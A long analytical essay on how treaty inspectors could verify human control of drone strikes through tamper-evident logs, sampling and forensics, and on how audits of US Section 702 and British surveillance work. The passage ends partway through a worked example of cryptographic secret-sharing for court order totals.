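A supplier can find out how the military used its model only if somebody kept a record. An inspector also needs a record to find out whether a person ordered a drone strike, because by the time the inspector arrives, the attack is over and the drone has often destroyed itself. The inspector could instead examine the drone beforehand to try to confirm that it cannot attack without an order, which might seem easier.

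### Why inspectors cannot settle it beforehand

Arms inspectors usually examine objects. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of missiles, which included the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, a missile that looked like it from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

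No such measurement can identify an autonomous drone, because the same drone can be autonomous or remote-controlled depending on its software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers whether inspectors could read the software instead. Armies would almost certainly refuse, since an enemy who knew what a drone could recognise would know how to hide from it. Even if an army agreed, it could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left, so the inspection could not establish whether a later attack was under human control.

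Inspectors could check a limit on visible features more easily. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) mention size, weight and payload as possibilities, but such a limit would also restrict drones that people control.

Inspections and intelligence before a war still have some value. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) argues that the most powerful autonomous weapons, such as swarms that attack tanks, would need large-scale testing that an army would find hard to hide. This is less true of simple weapons. Hobbyists have built paintball guns that automatically find and shoot at people, and the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia used a cheap commercial computer.

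### Black boxes and glass boxes

In a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. Their treaty would require an accountable person to select each target and order each attack by a remotely operated weapon. The army would record every attack and keep the records secret while they were still useful to an enemy. At first, inspectors would receive only a hash of each record, which is a short code computed from the file without revealing its contents. Any change to the file would change the hash, so when the army handed over the record months later, inspectors could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

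The scheme uses two kinds of recorder. A "black box" stores the full record, which stays with the army. A "glass box", so called because everyone may examine its hardware and software, stores the hashes. The control station and the weapon would each have one of each.

| Location | Black box | Glass box |
|---|---|---|
| Control station | What the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands, the commands, and who the operator and commander were | A hash of this record and the time of the order |
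| Weapon | Data from the weapon, including when it fired | A hash of this data, the time of firing and a copy of the control station's code |

Gubrud and Altmann call the combination of the control station's hash and time stamp a "use of force identifier". They also suggest that the operator and the commander each carry a physical key containing an identity code, and that the weapon should work only with both keys. An officer could still lend someone a key, and Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command.

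The proposed treaty implementation organisation would register every remotely operated weapon, check that the glass boxes were working, and collect the hashes. Later it would ask for some of the original records and investigate suspicious attacks. Altmann also wants it to visit bases and observe military exercises. He thinks such an organisation would suit an international treaty better than having governments inspect each other, and he models it on the one that inspects chemical weapons sites.

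### One attack, from the order to the inspection

Suppose an operator is watching an enemy radar station through a drone's camera. At 14:02:10 the operator selects the radar as a target. The commander looks at the same pictures and agrees, and at 14:03:05 the operator gives the order to fire. The control station's black box saves everything from just before the selection until just after the order. The station's glass box hashes that record, producing a value that begins with 7c1e, and adds the time.

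The drone launches a missile at 14:03:06. Its own glass box detects the launch and records the time and a hash of the drone's data. Immediately afterwards, the control station sends its code over the radio link, and the drone's glass box stores that too.

Five weeks later an inspector visits the base and downloads the contents of both glass boxes. The inspector can already see from them that the order came a second before the launch, but cannot tell what the drone attacked. The copy of the code on the drone also shows that the drone was in contact with that control station at the time.

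Eight months later, the treaty implementation organisation selects this attack for a check and asks for the original records. It recomputes the hash and compares it with the one it already holds. If the two match, nobody has changed the records since the attack, and the inspectors can watch what the operator saw and did during the 55 seconds between selecting the target and firing. If an official had lengthened the video to make the decision look more careful, or replaced the commander's name, the hashes would differ.

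If the drone's software had selected the radar and fired without an order, its glass box would have recorded a launch with no matching code from a control station. If someone had added an order afterwards to cover this up, its time stamp would be later than the launch. The army would have to explain a missing code or a late time stamp.

Drones that explode on impact need a different procedure because their glass boxes would not survive. They would send their data to the control station just before the attack, and the station would compute and store both hashes. All the evidence would then come from equipment at one site, so inspectors would lose the advantage of having records in two places. Altmann says experts still have to work out the rules for these weapons. This is a large gap because single-use attack drones are now among the most common uncrewed weapons.

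Jamming could also make a lawful attack look like a breach. If a munition loses its link after an officer has approved the target, it cannot receive the control station's code after the attack. The rules could let the control station send a code with the approval instead. The scheme would not work for drones with no antenna, like those Ukrainian investigators examined.

Altmann expects the equipment to cost little compared with the weapons. Armies already record remote-controlled attacks, and the software for computing hashes is widely used. He is probably right about the control stations, since each can launch many drones. Sending inspectors to every station during a war would be harder, so he suggests they could also collect the codes over a secure connection.

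### How many records inspectors need to check

Inspectors could not watch the video of every attack in a long war, but they could learn a lot from a random sample. If a proportion *p* of the recorded attacks break the rule and inspectors check *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of recorded attacks break the rule, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one breach. The table shows how much harder it is to find rarer breaches.

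| Share of recorded attacks that break the rule | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many attacks there were. A sample of 300 is almost as informative about 100,000 attacks as about 10,000, so a fairly small organisation could monitor a large war. If each inspector completed one check per working day, two inspectors could do 300 in about seven months.

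However, an army can pass such a test even if it broke the rule. If it did so in 250 of 50,000 recorded attacks, or 0.5%, there would still be about a 22% chance that a sample of 300 contained none of those attacks. Inspectors may also fail to recognise a breach. If 1% of attacks broke the rule and inspectors recognised only half of the breaches they looked at, their chance of finding at least one would fall from 95% to 78%.

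The sample also has to be random, so the army must not choose it or know beforehand which records inspectors will request. In the 2013 version of the scheme, the organisation would ask for records only when it had enough evidence to suspect a breach. Altmann's 2024 version also allows random checks. This is an important improvement because random checks don't require one government to accuse another, which governments are reluctant to do, as the unused challenge inspections for chemical weapons suggest.

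### Attacks that nobody recorded

The formula applies only to attacks in the records. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 attacks, of which 9,900 are under human control and properly recorded. In the other 100, autonomous drones without recorders choose the targets. Inspectors will find no breach whether they check 300 records or all 9,900.

Making the records more secure does not solve this. Engineers can link the entries in a log by making each new hash depend on the one before, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. But as Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, this cannot reveal an event that was never logged. Zhao writes about office software, but the reasoning also applies to weapons. In Zhao's main example, a company says that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. An auditor could test this by comparing the agent's log with the log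 of the company's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through. One email without a valid approval would disprove the claim. To confirm it, the auditor would need to know that the gateway had recorded every email, and then match each one to an approval.

No gateway counts every attack on a battlefield, so inspectors would have to build a second list of attacks from witnesses, satellite images, hospital reports, recovered fragments and the enemy's records. They could then pick an attack from that list and ask the army for the matching code. If 1% of the drone strikes on the list had no code, inspectors who checked 300 at random would again have a 95% chance of finding at least one strike without a code.

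This check works only if inspectors can tell whose weapon caused the explosion. An army with no matching record could reply that the other side fired, or that the damage came from artillery, which the treaty would not cover. The second list would also be thinnest where few people live, but most of the civilians the rule should protect live elsewhere. Registering weapons would help a little, because inspectors who found fragments of an unregistered drone would have evidence of a breach even if they could not reconstruct the attack.

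### What a hand on a button can show

A complete, unaltered record can show that an operator pressed a button, but not that the operator decided carefully. A black box could have recorded the 20-second approvals that an Israeli officer described in the case of Lavender, and hash checks would have confirmed only that the record was unaltered.

Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians *without* relying on a machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. They would even rule out relying on data that a machine has processed. Few modern armies could meet that standard, since software sharpens and combines most of the images that officers see. But inspectors could use the records to test a weaker version of it. They could check whether the screen showed a picture of the target or only a coloured marker, and how long that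 image stayed up before the operator fired.

Such evidence is better at disproving control than at establishing it. If the target appeared two seconds before the order, nobody weighed the risk to civilians in that time. If it appeared a minute before, the operator might have studied it closely or been talking to a colleague. Zhao likewise says that no log can show what the person who approved an action understood. Inspectors could learn more by comparing many records. An operator who takes almost exactly the same time over every target, and never rejects one, is probably not deciding anything. An army that tests its reviewers with false targets could also give inspectors the results.

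### Evidence from wreckage and behaviour

In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, the drone warfare researcher Kallenborn (2025) recommends collecting drones that crash or fail and examining them as forensic evidence. This method needs no cooperation from the army. There are many opportunities to use it, because Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones and lost a great many of them.

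Investigators may be able to recover flight logs, images and software, and missing parts can also be informative. Kallenborn considers the lack of any means of receiving orders strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously. In the Zaporizhzhia case, the lack of antennas on similar drones, together with the onboard computers, made the investigators' account plausible. Neither clue would have been enough alone. Some drones in Ukraine have no radio antenna because a person controls them through an optical fibre, and others fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

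Kallenborn also thinks that the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone could not attack autonomously. This evidence is becoming weaker as engineers fit models onto ordinary processors. In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) ran an image classifier on a microcontroller, the kind of small, cheap chip that controls sensors and household appliances. Judging by their figures, each run took a little over a second, which is too slow to steer a drone at a moving car but might be fast enough to recognise a parked one.

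A drone's behaviour in flight can suggest whether a person is controlling it. If it reacts to a new threat faster than a person could, software probably made the decision. Controlling hundreds of drones that each adapt to events would take an implausible number of operators, and Altmann suggests that a swarm which splits into many independent groups should prompt a request for records. But a quick reaction might be a manoeuvre to avoid a missile, and software can steer hundreds of drones around obstacles while an officer chooses what they attack.

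Armies can defeat much of this by encrypting the data or making a drone self-destruct. Investigators also need comparison data, which are easier to get for commercial drones than for military ones. Even a good reconstruction may not settle an argument between governments. In 2021, a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way, though he acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology.

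Forensics and the recording scheme are therefore most useful together. Wreckage provides a sample of attacks that the army did not select, and the army's records could show whether someone was controlling a drone that had the equipment to act alone. If inspectors recover a drone with an AI chip and a radio, the state that launched it can easily clear itself by producing a record whose hash matches. A refusal would be some evidence that no one was controlling the drone, though a state might also refuse in order to protect a secret.

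### Checks on chips and data centres

Researchers have proposed more ambitious ways to verify what an AI system is doing, using the chips it runs on. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

1. Security features inside AI chips that log what the chips do.
2. Devices that intercept data passing between chips.
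3. Sensors that measure such things as electricity use.
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Spying by other governments.

If the three technical layers worked, an inspector could compare the computations a data centre's operator declared with the records from the centre's chips and electricity meters. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round these layers until engineers make substantial progress.

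They also limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and note that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. Running 2,000 chips for 90 days takes 4.32 million chip-hours. If engineers trained a model to recognise propane tanks using eight chips for a week, they would use 1,344 chip-hours, or about 0.03% of that amount. A system that measured a data centre's activity to within 1% could miss the training of 32 such models.

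After training, engineers copy the small model onto a drone, and no meter in the data centre registers when the drone uses it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI models in use and finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. But none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and the review treats models on people's own devices as a gap in coverage.

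Inspectors could instead try to verify the computer on the drone. The system that Kiri and colleagues built produces a proof that a particular model processed real input from the device's own camera or other sensor. It added only 0.83 milliseconds to each run, so speed is not an obstacle. But its security depends on the model's supplier being honest and on nobody physically tampering with the chip. Those assumptions are reasonable for a company that worries about hackers, but an army under inspection would own the drone, choose the model and have staff who could tamper with the chip.

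Secure chips also shift the question of trust to their manufacturer and to whoever checks the results, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says of its own proposal. Russia is unlikely to accept an American company's word about American drones, and the United States would be just as wary of a Chinese chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature, and warns that security that works in data centres may fail in devices outside them. The paper recommends equipment that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because tamper-proof equipment is unrealistic. At a minimum, glass boxes would also need to show signs of tampering.

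### Proofs that reveal very little

A zero-knowledge proof can remove some of the need for trust, because it lets someone show that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. The operator of an AI model publishes a short fingerprint of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After running the model, the operator answers random challenges about the arithmetic. One common technique halves the problem in each round, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. An operator who had cheated would almost certainly give at least one wrong answer.

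*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took almost 15 minutes. Some newer systems are much faster. The company Attestable has produced proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens (pieces of words) a second on one data-centre chip.

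Even if these proofs were easier to produce, they would not establish human control. An army could use one to show that the model that recommended a target was the version its testers had approved, but not that the model's satellite image was up to date, that no other model had ranked the same targets, or that an officer had thought about the recommendation. If Maven did recommend the school in Minab from old information, a proof of its calculations would have confirmed that it processed that information correctly.

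The same mathematics could still improve Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. If a record has only a single hash, inspectors need the whole record to check it. Xia and colleagues describe *commitments*, which fix a large amount of data but let its owner reveal chosen parts and prove that they are original. An army could use one to disclose the commander's identity, the times and a few images of the target while keeping the rest of the video secret. This would require far less computing than proving what a large model did.

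Whistleblowers may be more useful than any chip. Baker and colleagues think that programmes to protect whistleblowers need no new technology, though the programmes' success depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. A few engineers could keep quiet about a prototype, but if an army used autonomous drones routinely, thousands of operators and mechanics would know that the drones did not wait for orders. Gubrud and Altmann want national laws to require soldiers to refuse to take part in attacks made without human control and to report them.

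### "Technically unverifiable"

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president until 2021, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commission opposed a global ban but recommended that the Pentagon and the Department of Energy develop ways to verify future agreements without revealing sensitive operational details.

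Altmann partly agrees with this verdict. He considers it virtually impossible to confirm beforehand that an armed drone cannot attack autonomously, but he argues that inspectors can check afterwards, with adequate certainty, whether a person controlled its attacks. He sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle, and says governments have sometimes used supposed verification problems as a pretext for rejecting arms control.

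The commission was right about what a weapon can do, but Altmann's scheme concerns what a weapon did. His kind of evidence could support a treaty that forbids only autonomous attacks. It would do little to reassure a government that fears a surprise attack by autonomous swarms, because a rival could comply for years and then change the software on the first day of a war. The scheme would expose the breach only after the attack.

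Altmann also calls his proposal a general concept that needs further research and testing, and wants computer scientists to study ways of cheating. His claim of "adequate" certainty is therefore a prediction. It is most plausible for large, reusable drones whose owners want to demonstrate compliance, and least plausible for cheap single-use drones belonging to an army that wants to hide something. The commission's word "currently" was fair in 2021, and researchers have not yet shown that they can verify a hostile state's compliance. But "unverifiable" is too strong for an army willing to let inspectors see its records.

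### Inspection and military secrets

Even a government that intends to comply may refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring under any arms control agreement must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it helps the other side win a war. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

Their mathematical model shows why closer monitoring helps. Suppose a government secretly builds weapons. Let λ be the chance that it succeeds in a given period, after which its rival finds out anyway, and τ the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. The chance that the cheating comes to light is

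λ + τ(1 − λ).

If λ is 10% and the rival's spies give it a τ of 20%, the chance that a cheating government is found out is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 28%. If inspectors raise τ to 80%, the chance rises to 82%. A government will comply if this chance, multiplied by what it would lose by being found out, exceeds what it expects to gain by cheating. But the inspectors who raise τ also learn where the government's bases are weak. If they learn too much, the rival may do better by breaking the agreement and attacking.

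Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several cases. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed how weak its forces were. The most successful agreement of the period limited battleships and other large warships, which governments could count by spying on each other. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, so other governments suspected it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq actually feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

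Drones are hard to monitor. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), monitoring is harder when a military technology resembles a civilian one and when the two share facilities. This point comes from work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose examples include missile silos, which are easy to recognise from a distance, and fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Their *Dual Use Deception* (2023) treats the overlap between civilian and military uses as a central problem for arms control. Small attack drones are closer to fermenters than to silos. They contain commercial parts, and an inspector who visits a drone factory to look for autonomous weapons may see everything else it makes.

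Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme with this fear in mind. The army keeps its own records during the fighting, and inspectors see them only when they have lost most of their tactical value. But some secrets stay sensitive for more than a year. For example, a video reveals how clear a drone's camera footage is at night, and a set of videos reveals how officers choose targets. Letting the army disclose only parts of a record would reduce this risk.

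Each hash also has a time stamp, which could reveal military information. Someone who had the times could count an army's attacks each day, and might notice when it was running short of weapons. Gubrud and Altmann write that anyone who stole the organisation's database would find only gibberish, but this is true only of the hashes themselves. Daley similarly warns that an AI laboratory's rivals could infer the pace of its experiments from a series of seemingly harmless reports. The organisation could reduce the danger by keeping exact times secret until it checked an attack.

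Governments must also decide how much uncertainty they can tolerate, and they cannot calculate the answer from a formula. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from scientists, and each was a political judgment about the risk of missing an underground explosion and the risk of admitting spies. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests. A similar dispute could arise over whether inspectors should see 30 attack records or 3,000, and opponents of a treaty could always cite some breach that inspectors might miss as a reason to reject it.

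AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, found that the most durable verification systems arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. This was nearly true of nuclear missiles. A single drone that attacks without an order does not threaten a country's survival, so rivals have less reason to admit inspectors in return for a promise that it will not happen again. Large swarms could change this if they became able to destroy much of an army before it could react.

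Armies could begin keeping secure records before any treaty exists. Altmann suggests that they deposit hashes of these records with an intermediary trusted by both sides, who could later confirm that a recording was authentic. The same technique would work for target lists that people approve. If the Pentagon had deposited, on the day of the strike, a hash of the file on the Minab school and the record of its approval, outsiders could check any version it released later, though they would still depend on the Pentagon to release one.

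## Checking whether surveillance stayed within its limits

A database search leaves no trace outside the agency's own computers, unlike a drone strike, which leaves wreckage and witnesses, so people who check surveillance depend on records even more than arms inspectors do. Their one advantage is that the computer that runs a search can also log it. Section 702, the American programme for collecting foreigners' messages, has an unusually well-documented system of logs and audits, partly because the FBI broke the programme's rules so often.

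### From a search to a court report

Suppose an FBI analyst is investigating a foreign hacker and wants to know whether an American engineer was in contact with him. Before searching the collected messages for the engineer's email address, the analyst must write down why, based on specific facts, the search is likely to find foreign intelligence. A supervisor or an FBI lawyer must approve the search, except in an emergency. The system then stores the search term, the date, the analyst's name and the written reason.

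Staff of PCLOB, the US privacy board, wrote the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) while the board had too few members to vote on it. The report describes the later checks. Seven FBI auditors review the searches for Americans every week. Justice Department lawyers check each search again within 180 days and report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers them at its yearly review.

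The auditors apply three tests. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have a factual reason to expect to find it, and must design the search so that it doesn't bring up much else. An auditor can often judge the design from the search term alone. For example, a search for a common surname would return the messages of many unrelated people. The purpose is harder to judge, because an analyst who wanted to read a former partner's messages could invent a link between that person and the hacker, and an auditor who read only the log might believe it.

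### How the FBI's improper searches came to light

The checks used to be much less thorough. Justice Department lawyers visited a selection of FBI field offices, usually examining about 90 days of searches at each, and reached some small offices only once every four years. They still found enough violations to alarm the court, which described them in an April 2022 opinion. The opinion became public only in May 2023, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published a redacted version (ODNI, *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection*, 2023).

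*FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* (Broukhim and Jovanovic, 2023) quotes the opinion's figure of over 278,000 improper searches. The figure covers raw data that the government collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which includes more than Section 702. One analyst can search for thousands of people at once, so the figure doesn't mean that analysts made 278,000 separate bad decisions. In one search, an analyst looked up 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient links to foreign influence. Analysts also searched for 133 people arrested around the time of the 2020 racial justice protests.

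Poor software design caused many of the violations. FBI staff could search several databases from one screen, and the system included Section 702 data unless they opted out. In summer 2021 the FBI changed the default so that staff had to opt in. Searches for Americans fell 93%, from 3,171,012 in the first half of the year to 223,041 in the second. The drop is weak evidence that the new default worked because, according to PCLOB, one user had run almost all of the first-half searches in a few large batches, looking for potential victims of a Russian cyberattack.

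The audits detected the problem, though slowly, and the court warned that it might limit how many FBI staff could use the data. Voters did not learn of the problem for another 13 months.

### What the latest audits show

In 2024 Congress wrote several of the FBI's new rules into law and required the Justice Department to audit every search the FBI identifies as being for an American. The Justice Department still samples other searches. The FISC's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), in which the surveillance court approved the programme for another year, gives the error rates from successive reviews.

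| When the court reported the review | Searches that failed the three tests |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 1.8% |
| April 2024 | 4.2% |
| September 2024 | 1.1% |
| March 2025 | 0.9% |

The samples came from different offices, so small changes between rows mean little. The last row combines 17 field divisions, where reviewers found 171 failures in 19,364 searches. An auditor who looked only at the average would have missed that one division had 46 of those failures in only 396 searches, an error rate of 11.6%.

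The audit of every identified search for an American gives firmer figures. In the year after the 2024 law, 98.66% of these searches complied with all the rules and 99.3% passed the three tests. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer seemed to be conducting widespread improper searches. That review covered only one year, as Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) points out, so it is too early to say whether the improvement will last.

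The FBI also searches for far fewer Americans than before. Its published figures count each search term only once, even if an analyst looks up the same address ten times. Some of the decline probably reflects better judgment. But officials told the privacy board's staff that analysts also avoid searches because of the paperwork, the constant audits and the fear of punishment for a mistake. Justice Department lawyers have heard that some analysts now read through the messages by hand instead, which is slow and leaves no record in the search log of which American they were looking for.

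FBI searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and similar subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI suggested that the increase came from greater operational need and staff becoming more familiar with the rules, but it had not formally studied the reasons. Few of these searches broke the rules in the first year of data. Auditors can confirm that each search had an approved justification, but Congress still has to decide whether it wants the FBI to run this many.

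### Searches that nobody recorded

An audit of every search for an American depends on analysts labelling those searches correctly. In a quarterly report from December 2024, the government counted 2,275 FBI searches for Americans and 56 more that staff had wrongly recorded as not involving an American. The 56 include only the errors that someone noticed. A mislabelled search is left out of this audit, and reviewers may find it only if it is in one of their samples.

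A more serious gap came from a filter the FBI had used since 2014. After searching for a foreign target, an analyst could open a list of people who had been in contact with the target, choose one, and read that person's messages. The FBI treated this as sorting the results, so analysts did not have to give a reason or get approval, and the software did not record each use. Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter during a field office review in August 2024. In February 2025 they decided that using it counted as a new search, and the FBI switched it off. The FBI later restored it with the usual prompts and logging, but nobody can count how often analysts used it before then.

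The privacy board's staff think the filter did little harm, because it nearly always showed messages that the analyst's first search had already found. This largely answers the concern that analysts saw extra data, but it is less reassuring about whom they chose to read about. The rules require an analyst to justify singling out a particular American, but an analyst who had a good reason to search for a foreigner could then use the filter to single out any American on the list. The Justice Department found no sign that anyone had used the filter for improper searches of this kind, but it had no log of the filter's use to check. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the true number of searches for Americans in 2024 and 2025 is therefore unknown.

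The problem may be wider. According to The American Prospect (2026), the New York Times revealed in April 2026 that the judge who had just reapproved the programme objected to tools that analysts used to process messages. The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, cites press reports in its summary *FISA Section 702* (2026) that the FBI had been using a second, similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too.

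Outsiders cannot check these reports because the opinion is still secret. The government missed a legal deadline in September to declassify it (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. On 24 November the campaign group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion. Congress is deciding whether to revive Section 702 while voters cannot read the latest judgment on how agencies use it.

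### Secret rules and other databases

The filter went unrecorded for a decade because of how officials defined a search. An auditor compares what an analyst did with the rule as the government interprets it, so if the government secretly adopts a generous interpretation, the auditor will report full compliance. Such an interpretation made the bulk collection of Americans' phone records hard to challenge, and it may not be the last. In April 2026 Representative Thomas Massie said he had read a letter from Senator Ron Wyden describing a secret government interpretation of FISA law, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Massie could not tell the public what the interpretation was.

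The Section 702 audits also cover only Section 702 data. If an analyst looks up the engineer's movements in location data an agency has bought, the search leaves no entry in these logs. Other FBI powers have weaker checks. Agents can open an "assessment" of someone without the evidence they would need for a criminal investigation. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using ‘assessment’ authority* (2026) reports that Congress's auditors found the FBI had used this power to examine more than 1,000 journalists, religious organisations, politicians and others. The FBI undercounted its own violations because it relied on staff to report themselves and rarely audited them. A low number of reported violations may therefore just reflect a lack of auditing.

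### Errors in British surveillance and policing

British agencies and police forces must report many of their surveillance errors to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who publishes the totals. If an error caused someone significant harm, the commissioner must tell them about it, provided that doing so is in the public interest. In 2016, under an earlier commissioner, public authorities obtained about 750,000 items of communications data, such as who had called whom or which household had used an internet address. They reported about 1,100 errors, or roughly one for every 700 items.

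Even when errors are rare, some do serious harm. In some of these cases, police searched the homes of innocent people or arrested them on suspicion of crimes against children because someone had mistyped an internet address or misread a time. Such errors come to light because the police arrive at the wrong house. If an intelligence analyst reads the wrong person's messages and finds nothing interesting, no visible event reveals the mistake, so inspectors have to find it in the records.

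Live facial recognition is easier to audit from outside because the police act on its alerts in public. In 2019 Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published an independent evaluation of trials by London's Metropolitan Police. They watched officers during six deployments, in which the software produced 42 alerts that the researchers could assess. Operators rejected 16 as not credible. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. The software had misidentified 14 of the 22 people they stopped.

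The Metropolitan Police preferred to divide the false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%. Both calculations are legitimate, but the first is probably more relevant to the 14 people whom officers wrongly stopped. Fussey and Murray also found problems that no error rate would have shown. Officers tended to assume they should act on an alert, and some watchlist entries were out of date, so the software could correctly identify someone whose case the courts had already dealt with.

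Police also need laboratory tests, because street records cannot show whom the software missed. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the Metropolitan Police's newer software on volunteers. At the recommended setting, it recognised 89% of the people it should have. With a watchlist of 10,000 names, it wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000, and with a list of 1,000, about one in 60,000. The laboratory found no significant difference in accuracy between racial groups at that setting, though at looser settings the software wrongly matched Black people more often. Such tests cannot establish whether the police put the right people on the list or what officers do after an alert.

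### Why people who are watched in secret can rarely sue

In the Cardiff facial recognition case, Ed Bridges could sue because he had seen the police van. A campaigner writing on Techdirt complains that people whose messages an agency has searched have very few ways of finding out. American courts will not hear a case from someone who cannot show an injury.

The leading case is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 as soon as it became law in 2008. Their work required them to talk to people abroad whom the government was likely to target, such as the relatives of terrorism suspects. An appeals court let them proceed because they had a reasonable fear of surveillance. The Supreme Court reversed this by five votes to four, holding that a future injury must be "certainly impending". The majority thought the plaintiffs'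 fear depended on a chain of guesses:

1. The government would target their foreign contacts.
2. It would use Section 702 and not some other power.
3. The surveillance court would approve.
4. The interception would succeed.
5. The plaintiffs' own conversations would be among those intercepted.

Some plaintiffs had flown abroad to talk to people in person instead of by phone. The majority said the plaintiffs could not create a right to sue by spending money to avoid a harm that might never happen. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the interception was as likely as most future events people reasonably expect, because the government had the motive, the means and a record of doing it.

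In response to the complaint that nobody could ever challenge the law, the government's lawyer told the judges that prosecutors would notify defendants if they used evidence from such surveillance, and that those defendants could sue. Prosecutors had not been giving this notice. The Justice Department changed its practice later in 2013, and Agron Hasbajrami, who had already pleaded guilty to supporting terrorists, was among those then notified. His challenge eventually led to the warrant ruling of 2025.

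Notice to defendants helps only people whom the government prosecutes with evidence from surveillance. A journalist who is never prosecuted will never be notified that an analyst read her messages. Even proof of interception may not be enough for a lawsuit to succeed. In 2017 an appeals court allowed the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to sue the NSA because the foundation's internet traffic was so large that some interception was almost certain. The courts later dismissed the case because defending it would have required the government to reveal state secrets. Lawsuits therefore do little to check the internal audits, although they have occasionally exposed failures that the auditors missed.

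### Publishing totals that outsiders can check

Cryptography might let the public and the people under surveillance check some facts about the records without seeing them. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Jonathan Frankle, Sunoo Park, Daniel Shaar, Shafi Goldwasser and Daniel Weitzner designed a system for American court orders that make companies hand over customers' data. Judges often keep such orders secret for years, and sometimes nobody remembers to unseal them.

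Each time a judge signs an order, the court publishes a cryptographic *commitment* to it in a public ledger that nobody can erase. In a simple version, the court adds a long random number to the order and publishes the hash of both. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a likely order, such as one for a particular suspect's email, and check whether its hash appeared in the ledger. When the order becomes public, the court also reveals the random number, so anyone can confirm that the order hasn't changed.

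The agency then sends its demand to the company and publishes a commitment to that demand, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the demand stays within the order. For instance, if the judge allowed the agency to obtain data from three accounts, the agency can prove that its demand covers no more than three without revealing whose they are. The company publishes a commitment to its response in the same way.

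Courts can also calculate national totals without telling one another their own figures. Suppose three courts approved 12, 7 and 21 orders. Each court splits its figure into three "shares", choosing two at random and setting the third so that the last two digits of the sum of all three give its figure. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other courts.

| Court | Secret figure | Share for court A | Share for court B | Share for court C |
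|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 45 | 80 | 87 |
| B | 7 | 30 | 61 | 16 |
| C | 21 | 9 | 52 | 60 |
| Last two digits of the sum | | 84 | 93 | 63 |

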